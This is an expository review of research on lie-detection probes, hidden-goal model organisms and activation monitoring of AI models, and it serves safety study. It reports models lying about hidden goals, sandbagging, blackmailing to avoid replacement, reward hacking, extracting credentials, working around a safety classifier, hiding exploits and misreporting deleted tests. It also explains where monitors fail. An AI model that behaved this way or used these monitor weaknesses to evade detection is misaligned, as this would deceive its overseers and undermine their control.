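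The researchers therefore also used tasks that were unlike the training data and depended on the belief indirectly. In one, the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases, and the Qwen 3.6 ones did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. These results are better evidence of belief than a denial alone, but they cover only three of the seven kinds of organism.

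### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses no activations. The first was the instruction-trained probe, this time with a correctly calibrated cut-off. The second, Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The classifier asks the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after its reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of yes and no.

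| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an advantage in the comparison because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

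Balanced accuracy makes the two probes look worse than AUROC does because it depends on the usual cut-off, which flags 1% of ordinary chat replies. A probe that caught 4% of the lies and flagged no honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if nearly all the lies scored above the honest answers. The probes' AUROCs of 0.75 mean that their scores still partly separated the trained lies from honest answers, but the cut-off set on ordinary chat was poorly placed to distinguish them.

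Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the decline by giving an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model the system prompts for the gender organisms. The instruction-trained probe again did badly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie, whether the lie is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning made the trained lies harder for it to detect.

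One possible reason is that the system prompt states the user's gender, so the denial contradicts text in the model's context. After fine-tuning, the contradicted information exists only in the model's weights. A probe that compares a reply with the preceding text would therefore do well with the system prompt and badly after fine-tuning.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that a detector was worse at identifying lies that two Llama models told without being instructed to. Its score, a paired version of AUROC, was 0.90–1.00 on instructed lies but 0.53–0.72 on uninstructed ones. The uninstructed lies were a small minority, making up 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive replies.

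Al Zami and colleagues extracted a knowledge direction by comparing questions a model can and can't answer, then tested it on older models trained to hide the user's gender. It scored a few hundredths above the range of random directions on Llama, but not above that range on Mistral. As a control, they also had the original model read the fine-tuned model's transcripts. This is useful because a probe that separates lies from honest answers equally well in both models must be responding to the text.

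### Why checking a belief is circular

To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, a bias that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. If a model never revealed its goal in its reasoning or in any other task, researchers could not confidently label its denials as lies and include them in a test set. Lies that one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect.

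How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a lie detector will be one useful tool among many in an audit, from a strong hope, that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. Under the weak hope, a detector could help even if it responded to general misbehaviour instead of lying, since an auditor would combine it with other evidence. Under the strong hope, an auditor could claim, for example, a 95% chance that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. Such claims would be valuable because a single harmful action can look like a mistake, while a model's stable belief that it has a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

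Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and the weak hope is plausible. Their most encouraging result is that all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. Perhaps more capable models represent more clearly whether they are being honest. But all the lies in this comparison were prompted, so the result doesn't show that trained lies also become easier to detect.

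### Three criteria for belief

FAR.AI published a much more optimistic study in October 2026. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, make no attempt to detect deceptive intent. Their target is a knowing falsehood, and they accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a tool the model has used.
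- The model makes the statement reliably when nothing pushes it to do otherwise, but contradicts it under some pressure that researchers would expect to have this effect.
- The model does well on training data that it could only have learned by internalising the statement.

The first kind gives what they call contextual falsehoods, which anyone can identify from the transcript. The other two give introspective falsehoods, which depend on facts about the particular model. A denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because the same words would be true if they came from a model with no such goal.

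The third criterion is the most open to dispute. Smith and colleagues say that researchers can't assume fine-tuning has produced a belief and need to test for it as they would in any other model. It is also hard to show that a model couldn't have learned its training data without forming the belief, such as by memorising when to issue a denial.

### Training on lies that anyone can identify

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 varied transcripts, nearly all labelled from the context alone. About three-quarters consist of existing dialogues followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both honest and dishonest answers are followed by "yes" in some transcripts and "no" in others, so a probe can't succeed by associating one of these words with lying.

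The main probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange, so it doesn't correspond to a single direction. Simpler probes that averaged the scores from one direction per layer did almost as well on the models trained to hide a goal, with a median AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

The researchers used the probes in an indirect way. After the model's reply, they asked whether it had responded truthfully and inserted each possible answer in turn. They then computed:

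contrast score = probe score with "Yes" inserted − probe score with "No" inserted

If the earlier reply was a lie, "Yes" is also false and "No" is true, so the difference between their scores should be large. An odd context that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference.

The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on AI agents told to carry out a hidden side task, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agents' actions.

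For the second criterion, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then added a hint for a different answer. When a model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The main probe was almost perfect in the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. Because the follow-up question is about the hint's effect and not about which answer is correct, it partly avoids the problem that a model might come to believe the hinted answer, as Gemini seemed to believe it was Qwen.

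In all but the smallest model, the probes also had AUROCs of at least 98% on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. Another language model labeled whether each answer was false, so the labels don't directly show what the models believed.

### The same denial, true or false

The researchers used the seven Qwen 3.6 model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and built an eighth. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and removed its reasoning from the transcript before applying the probe. They also compared two organisms that both denied having a particular goal, one falsely and one truthfully. A monitor that reads only the answers has no basis for telling these denials apart, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

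The table shows how well the probe separated each organism's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of other goals. The self-report score is a simple baseline that doesn't read activations. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

| Hidden behaviour | Probe (AUROC) | Self-report (AUROC) | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
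|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider | 99.7% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Protects animals | 94% | 92% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 85% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 86% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 91% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 97% | 48% | 74% |
| Fails at maths in English | 63% | 72% | 5% | 6% |

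The last two columns use a cut-off that flags at most 2% of each organism's honest denials. The median share of lies caught is about 40% for both methods, and the median AUROC is 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for self-report. So on average, reading the activations was no better than measuring how likely the model was to admit the lie. The probe was better for some organisms and clearly worse for the two that hide the user's gender.

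This weakens the case for using the probe more than the case that the organisms have beliefs. Their output probabilities distinguish their false denials from their true ones, which suggests that most of them represent the difference somehow. But a main reason for reading activations is that they might reveal information missing from a model's output, and here the output probabilities already reveal the difference. To test whether probes have this advantage, researchers would need organisms whose output probabilities don't distinguish false denials from true ones.

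A probe's failure can be hard to interpret, as with the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has the goal when asked about it without earlier context. As support, they cite the result that an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also caught only 6% of these lies. They note that the organism tends to reason that it is trained to underperform, not simply that it underperforms. The probe's AUROC rose to 93% when they put an example of the organism answering a maths question earlier in the conversation.

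This explanation may be right, but it uses the failure of two detectors as evidence that there was little to detect. The test also included only lies where the reasoning showed the goal. When the conversation already contains a deliberately wrong answer, the denial contradicts the context, and the probe was trained on that kind of falsehood. The 93% therefore doesn't show that the probe can detect this organism's goal from its weights alone.

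### One model, two personas

The model trained to promote a cloud provider has this goal only when its system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, not when it says the user is on the free tier. It recommended a fictional company called Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers about GPUs, and never recommended it to free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal.

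The probe detected the false denials almost perfectly for enterprise customers, but for free users it flagged only 2% of the same denials and its AUROC fell to 75%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate free-tier persona that, in a sense, believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag these denials.

The comparison also helps rule out the possibility that probes did well in the table by recognising a familiar topic. The lies all concern a topic on which the organism had special training, while the honest denials concern other topics. Here the topic and the model are the same in both settings, and most of the signal disappears when the goal is absent. The 75% could still reflect a smaller effect of topic, and the other seven organisms have no such control.

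A probe measures what the model represents in the present context, which is a serious limitation for an audit because the auditor might not know which context activates a hidden goal. Someone who tested the model only as a free user would find no sign of a goal that it would pursue with enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that using probes for ambitious audits before release will require a better understanding of personas. Even with the right persona active, a probe for knowing falsehoods would miss a harmful aim that the model had no need to lie about.

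### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven kinds of organism that both studies used. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and Did-You-Lie had 0.75. Their probe scored higher on every group except maths, where it scored 0.70 and Did-You-Lie scored about 0.74.

Much of the gap comes from how much of the activations each probe uses. Did-You-Lie uses one layer and one token. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the median AUROC was 0.74–0.86 at the deeper layers, so the larger probe accounts for 0.09 to 0.21 of the difference in AUROC. Other differences could explain the rest, but nobody has tested them one at a time. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on answers about which country a city is in, the two studies used different questions and honest controls, and Cooney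 and colleagues also included organisms built on Qwen 3.5 in their average.

The 0.94 also comes from transcripts that still included the organism's reasoning, which may have helped the probe. On the two gender organisms, the probe averaged 0.95 in this comparison but 0.81 and 0.83 in the main test, where the reasoning had been removed.

The headline results differ partly because Cooney and colleagues stress balanced accuracy, while Hollinsworth and colleagues stress AUROC. A probe that catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.69, which isn't far above the 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. The newer study's cut-off also relied on each organism's own honest denials, which a real auditor might not have.

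These rates fit the weak hope better than the strong one. If an auditor starts with a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a certain goal, a flag from the probe raises that chance to about 69%, which would justify a closer look. The absence of a flag lowers it only to about 6%. Asking more questions would help less than expected, because the misses are concentrated in particular organisms. The probe caught 94% of one organism's lies and 5% of another's, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one a new model resembled. Neither study trained its organisms to evade the detectors, so a model under pressure to evade them could be even harder to catch.

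## Concept vectors and probes in production models

Researchers have no set of confirmed lies or hidden aims on which to test a probe in a production model. They know a model organism's goal because they trained the model to have it, but nobody knows a production model's goals in that way. Anthropic has nevertheless published activation readings from versions of its Claude models that attempted blackmail, cheated on coding tests or hid what they had done. The evidence that these readings track the concepts they are labeled with is indirect and comes from controlled changes to prompts, steering and comparisons between different tools.

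### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers extracted directions for 171 emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each emotion, ran the stories back through the model and looked for the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion. The labels therefore refer to the emotions of fictional characters rather than to any state of the model.

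A vector built this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" reading just before the reply went up and the "calm" reading went down. Because the wording was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the vectors respond partly to the model's estimate of the danger. But it doesn't distinguish something like fear from a representation of danger.

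The vectors also predicted the model's preferences. Given pairs drawn from 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant, the model tended to choose the activity that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option increased its preference for that option.

The study's blackmail test casts the model as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" reading first rose while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again as the model wrote its response, peaked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, and fell once it went back to ordinary emails. The same vector therefore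 tracked the desperation of two characters, the executive and Alex, the role the model was playing. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning that they reflect whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, so a high reading doesn't show whose emotion it is.

An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector to the early version raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate dose of "anger" also increased blackmail, but a large one made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail too.

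The results were similar for reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. The researchers gave the model coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, such as summing a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" reading rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would satisfy only the tests, and fell when the shortcut passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

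Subtracting the "calm" vector led the model to cheat with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A vector can therefore affect behaviour without leaving a trace in the text. Because the researchers added the vector themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without such intervention.

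In the blackmail test, the model's aim was presumably to avoid replacement, which was already fairly clear from its written reasoning. The desperation vector affected how likely the model was to use extreme means to that end, but desperation is not itself an aim. As with refusal, changing behaviour by steering doesn't establish what a vector represents.

### Monitoring a model during training

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, combines emotion vectors with other tools. These include persona vectors, extracted from prompts that tell the model to adopt different personalities, and features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Another is an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of the model retrained to take the activation at one token and describe its content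 in words. The verbaliser can make up details, so Anthropic trusts it more when it mentions the same concept consistently, especially at several tokens. These readings come from early versions of Mythos Preview, and the released model may behave differently.

The broadest use of the features was to search training transcripts. The developers chose features for a list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based program sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the developers removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading or writing fiction about the concept. They then reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

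The need for that filtering shows that the features respond to content. A deception feature can be active when the model is only reading about deception, so whether the model is deceiving anyone has to be judged in the review. If the training transcripts were just like the calibration set, about 1% of them would exceed the cut-off for each feature, whatever the model was doing, so the cut-off is not an error rate.

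The search was still useful. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model couldn't do its task with the tools provided, so it used the computer's application finder to run commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active. A reader can confirm the behaviour in both cases from the transcript, so the feature only has to be good enough to help someone find it.

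A third case is harder to interpret. The task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying them. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode would teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as morally wrong. But the task called for deleting the files, so it is not obvious what would be wrong with emptying them, and the transcript is not enough to establish that the model saw anything wrong with it.

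### Awareness of crossing a line

Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal by means the user hadn't authorised. In one session, a user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process that supervised it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected that process, and became more active during the memory scan. The verbaliser's output described an attempt to extract secrets.

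Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as unsafe or as crossing boundaries, but that neither tool gives clear evidence it knew they were explicitly wrong. Even the weaker conclusion requires distinguishing the model's judgement of an action from the action's subject matter, which is difficult here because commands for reading another program's memory are closely associated with security risks.

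The second session is more informative because the readings didn't just reflect the text. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, but then left a place in the script for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while it wrote the comment, which mentioned none of these things. The verbaliser, however, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate and the decision to leave the setting to the user as "the right call".

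The two tools' results are compatible if, as Anthropic suggests, the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. An evasion feature would then be active both in a model trying to defeat its overseers and in one that thought it had found an acceptable compromise, so its activity alone would not distinguish between those aims. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 goes further, stating that interpretability indicates that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. On that reading of the features, the Mythos Preview sessions would support this claim only in a weak sense of "aware".

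On the transcript about credentials, subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Surprisingly, adding the feature at moderate strength also reduced the search, this time because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic thinks that such features represent both the transgressive action and its badness, so weak steering makes the model consider the action and strong steering makes it refuse. If so, a high activation could precede either the action or a refusal, and the feature alone would not reliably predict the model's decision.

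Emotion vectors also affected these actions. The researchers cut transcripts off just before a destructive step, such as deleting files without being asked, and had the model continue. Unexpectedly, adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made the model deliberate less and take destructive steps more often. Adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for "perfectionist" and "cautious". Without steering, pleasant-emotion readings were also higher on average before destructive steps than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think.

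### Cover-ups

In rare cases, early versions of the model also hid what they had done. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, by inserting code into a configuration file, where it would run with greater privileges. The model wrote the code to disable itself afterwards, and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that this reason is technically plausible, but a strategic-manipulation feature was active as the model ran the cleanup, and the verbaliser's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

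Activation readings would be most valuable in cases like this, where the same code fits both an innocent aim and a guilty one. Here the readings favour the guilty aim. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same feature and verbaliser descriptions appear when a model removes temporary changes during legitimate security work. Two transcripts chosen for their alarming behaviour can't show how often that happens.

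In the other cover-up, the model's instructions barred it from the database records that held the answer. While fixing an unrelated fault, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It submitted the leaked value and widened the margin of error around it, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information were strongly active, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as it chose the range.

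A change in a feature's activation within one transcript is better evidence than a single high activation, because the topic, the prompt and the model stay the same. In this case, though, the decisive evidence of the model's aim is the sentence it wrote. The features are consistent with that sentence, which is a mild reason to trust them, but they add little evidence about the aim.

Two further episodes from training lack any such sentence. In the first, the model was told not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and, at the top of its script, set an otherwise unused variable, "No_macro_used", to true. The verbaliser's output at that line described a marker meant to signal compliance to potential checkers. In the second, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. It broke another test, deleted that test's file and reported success without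 mentioning the deletion. According to the verbaliser, the model was reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, although it never wrote about grading.

The autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader in the second episode. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser because its descriptions recurred at many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, but the task's system prompt stated that reward would come mostly from passing the tests, so the model had information about grading throughout. The model could also represent a grader without acting to fool it, and Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

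### Emotions or situations

During repeated failure, the readings in Mythos Preview resemble those in Sonnet 4.5. When someone asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that can't be proved, the "desperate" reading rose during its genuine attempts. The reading dropped when the model settled on proving only the trivial case where the variables are zero, then rose briefly when the model doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" replaced "desperate" as the model presented a final proof, which was wrong. In another transcript, a tool returned no output, and the "desperate" reading built up over 847 attempts to work around the problem.

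Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that two explanations fit these results. The first, which Anthropic favours, is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's, whether or not it feels anything. The second is that the model represents its situation, including how many options remain, how likely anyone is to be watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from stories about desperate characters will partly align with the model's representation of having run out of options.

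Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the emotion vectors all lay along the first axis. Being stuck on a task puts the activation at (3, 4), and concealing a violation puts it at (0, 5). An emotion probe would read 3 for the first and 0 for the second, although both are equally far from the origin. Adding (3, 0) would move the model part of the way towards "stuck" and might well increase cheating, so steering would appear to confirm that the emotion causes the cheating. In a real model, 171 emotion vectors span at most 171 of what are probably thousands of dimensions, and a monitor based on them couldn't detect anything in the rest.

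Several findings favour the situational explanation. Paranoia is an unpleasant emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet their vectors had the same effect on destructive actions, which makes sense if both push the model towards treating its situation as risky. Peiris also notes that the emotion readings for tasks Mythos Preview preferred correlated consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but inconsistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). If desperation were driving the cheating, one might also expect adding its vector to produce visibly desperate text.

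Two of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. The first is that satisfaction over an incorrect proof is anomalous if the vectors track emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, and a model would give the same reading if it represented its proof as correct or was merely writing in a confident tone. The second is that unpleasant emotions seem to prevent destructive actions but precede reward hacking. However, desperation and paranoia are different emotions, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that it makes the emotional account hard to falsify. The situational account is also hard to falsify, since almost any change in a reading can be redescribed afterwards as a change in the situation.

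Some evidence favours the emotion interpretation. The ten emotion vectors closest to the unsafe-code feature are all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But those three have cosine similarities of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) tries to separate emotion from content when extracting directions, by using texts without emotion words and guiding the model to express different emotions. If the same texts are used for every emotion, the situation can't explain the differences in activations. But the extracted direction might represent expressing an emotion on request, which may not be what is active when a model gets stuck.

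Peiris's proposed test relies on the fact that Anthropic reported different tools for different episodes:

| Episodes | Emotion vectors | Autoencoder features | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Cover-ups | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Repeated failure, then cheating | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The main experiment would apply the emotion vectors to the cover-ups. If the emotion readings stay flat while features for concealment and manipulation are strongly active, the emotion vectors miss what matters most for safety in those episodes. The self-disabling code is an especially good case because the verbaliser's output described excitement while the model was building the exploit, and only strategy while the model was hiding the exploit. Peiris expects functional emotions to persist through both phases, but an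 emotional projection of the situation to fade in the second. A further test would check whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises.

The first test would show whether a monitor based on emotions could detect concealment, but it is less suited to deciding between the two explanations. A flat reading could come from a model that has functional emotions but conceals things without any emotion being active, and a clear reading could come from a situation that happens to align with an emotion. Timing isn't decisive either, because a representation of the situation could come first and still cause an emotional state that makes cheating more likely. A more direct test would vary one factor and hold the other fixed, for instance by removing only the emotional component of the "stuck" activations and checking whether the model still cheats.

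### Awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested might behave worse in real use, so developers want to measure this awareness even when the model doesn't mention it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then applied the verbaliser at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, and graded the verbaliser's descriptions for signs that the model took the conversation to be a test.

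In these automated audits, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no awareness of being evaluated, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some form of awareness, usually without the model mentioning it in its text. In one case, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium on a fictional darknet market. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser's output described a safety evaluation. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its own staff and found hidden awareness in seven (0.3%).

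In these audits, the researchers know that the conversation is a test, but not whether the model represents it as one. A conversation about buying uranium from a chatbot is far more likely to be a test than real, so the verbaliser, itself a language model, might supply the word "evaluation" when the activation encodes only the unusual content. Coding sessions are a poor control because they contain no such content. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in high-stakes real conversations. Testing the verbaliser on real conversations with people in crisis, for example, would give a better estimate of how much more common they are.

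The researchers also built a difference-in-means vector from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe the same situation without the announcement. Its readings were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's, so at least one of the two is a poor measure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of a later card, argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate awareness of testing. It also warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. The same concern applies to the verbaliser, which is a retrained version of the model whose activations it describes.

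Anthropic also tried suppressing awareness of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview. It subtracted three vectors, which represented recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. It did so at about the greatest strength that left the model's output coherent. For comparison, it used vectors from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as one about a train arriving and leaving. Suppression made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more, though it still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. The increase was mostly in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

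Claude Opus 4.6 had shown a similar pattern, and thezvi's commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't think it is being tested. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case suppressing those thoughts makes it worse at recognising misuse, and without steering it would be just as careful in real use. thezvi also notes that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without much affecting its unspoken awareness, at least by some measures. If so, the steered model may still have represented the audits as tests, and its behaviour isn't a reliable guide to what it would do without that awareness. Asking the steered model whether each request is harmful could help separate the two explanations. If suppression made it judge harmful requests to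 be harmless, that would support the second.

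## Theoretical limits on reading intent from activations

Better data, closer controls and larger probes might solve many of the problems described so far, but some limits would remain if some theoretical arguments are right.

The simplest limit follows from how a model computes. The model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the text so far determine every activation. Chance enters only when the model picks a token, which then becomes part of the text. Anyone with the weights and the text could compute the activations, so the activations can't contain information that isn't already in the weights and text together.

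### What activations add to the text

Mutual information makes this precise. I(Y; X) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase it:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the inequality to probes for grammar. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, applies it to monitoring. Let T be the text so far, H all the activations on that text, and θ the weights. Then for any fact Y:

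I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ)

For someone who knows the model's weights, the activations are exactly as informative as the text. That person can compute the activations from the text, and can recover the text from the activations because the model begins by encoding each token. A probe that reads only one activation may get less information.

The equation holds only "given θ", and an auditor who reads a transcript usually doesn't know what the weights imply. Suppose half of the models that could have written a certain denial have a hidden goal, and models with and without one write it in the same words, as two model organisms did. The transcript then gives 0 bits about whether the model has a hidden goal, while the activations could give up to 1 bit, which would be enough to determine it.

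This divides the six things a reading might track into two groups. The topic and the user's purpose are facts about the conversation. The model has access to this user only through the prompt, so an ideal reader couldn't learn more about either from the activations than from the prompt. The model's judgement of harm, its decision, its belief and its aim also depend on the weights, and activations can reveal facts about these that the text leaves open. The information argument therefore doesn't rule out reading intent.

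### A cheap summary of a long computation

Activations can be useful even to developers who have their model's weights, because nobody can work out what the model believes by reading billions of numbers. The equation seems to leave these developers nothing to gain, but it ignores limits on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. The message contains the enemy's plans, in the sense that unlimited computation would reveal them, but they are useless until someone decodes it. For a reader with limited computing power, the data-processing inequality can fail, because a calculation can make information usable. An activation can help such a reader because it is the result of a long calculation that the model has already done.

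This changes the baseline a probe should be compared with. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) propose measuring how much a probe can predict from a representation beyond what a simpler baseline already provides. For a deception probe, a sensible baseline is a monitor that reads the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues made this comparison with AI agents pursuing hidden side tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than did a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. The probe was also far cheaper to run. However, the monitor wasn't given the agent's reasoning, so this doesn't show that probes outperform monitors that read everything.

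In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations that produced a reply. They asked four models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint about the answer the user wanted. The monitors had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors read the original activations, while others read the same model's activations on an altered version of the conversation.

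| What the monitor read | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same text with an extra system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's relative confidence in its answer | 0.92–0.96 |

The original activations improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014. This is roughly what the information argument predicts, since two of the alterations kept every word. Paraphrasing hurt performance more, perhaps because a model's answer can depend on details of wording that paraphrasing removes.

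The original activations often had a larger advantage on examples where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint. The exact computation may therefore make some facts about a model's behaviour easier to read, even when a copy of the text contains the same information. But every version passed through the same model, so all of these activations carried information about its weights, and the experiment doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

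A method for reading activations can also lose information that they contain. Denamganaï tested natural language autoencoders, in which a verbaliser describes an activation in words and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar false ones. On a scale from 0% (its score with unrelated evidence) to 100% (a perfect score), it scored 92–100% when it read the transcript, but only 12% and about 25% when it read descriptions of activations from two models.

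In another test, a hint caused some of a model's answers. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Denamganaï also proves that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere, and the second model swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a person reading the description would draw the opposite conclusion.

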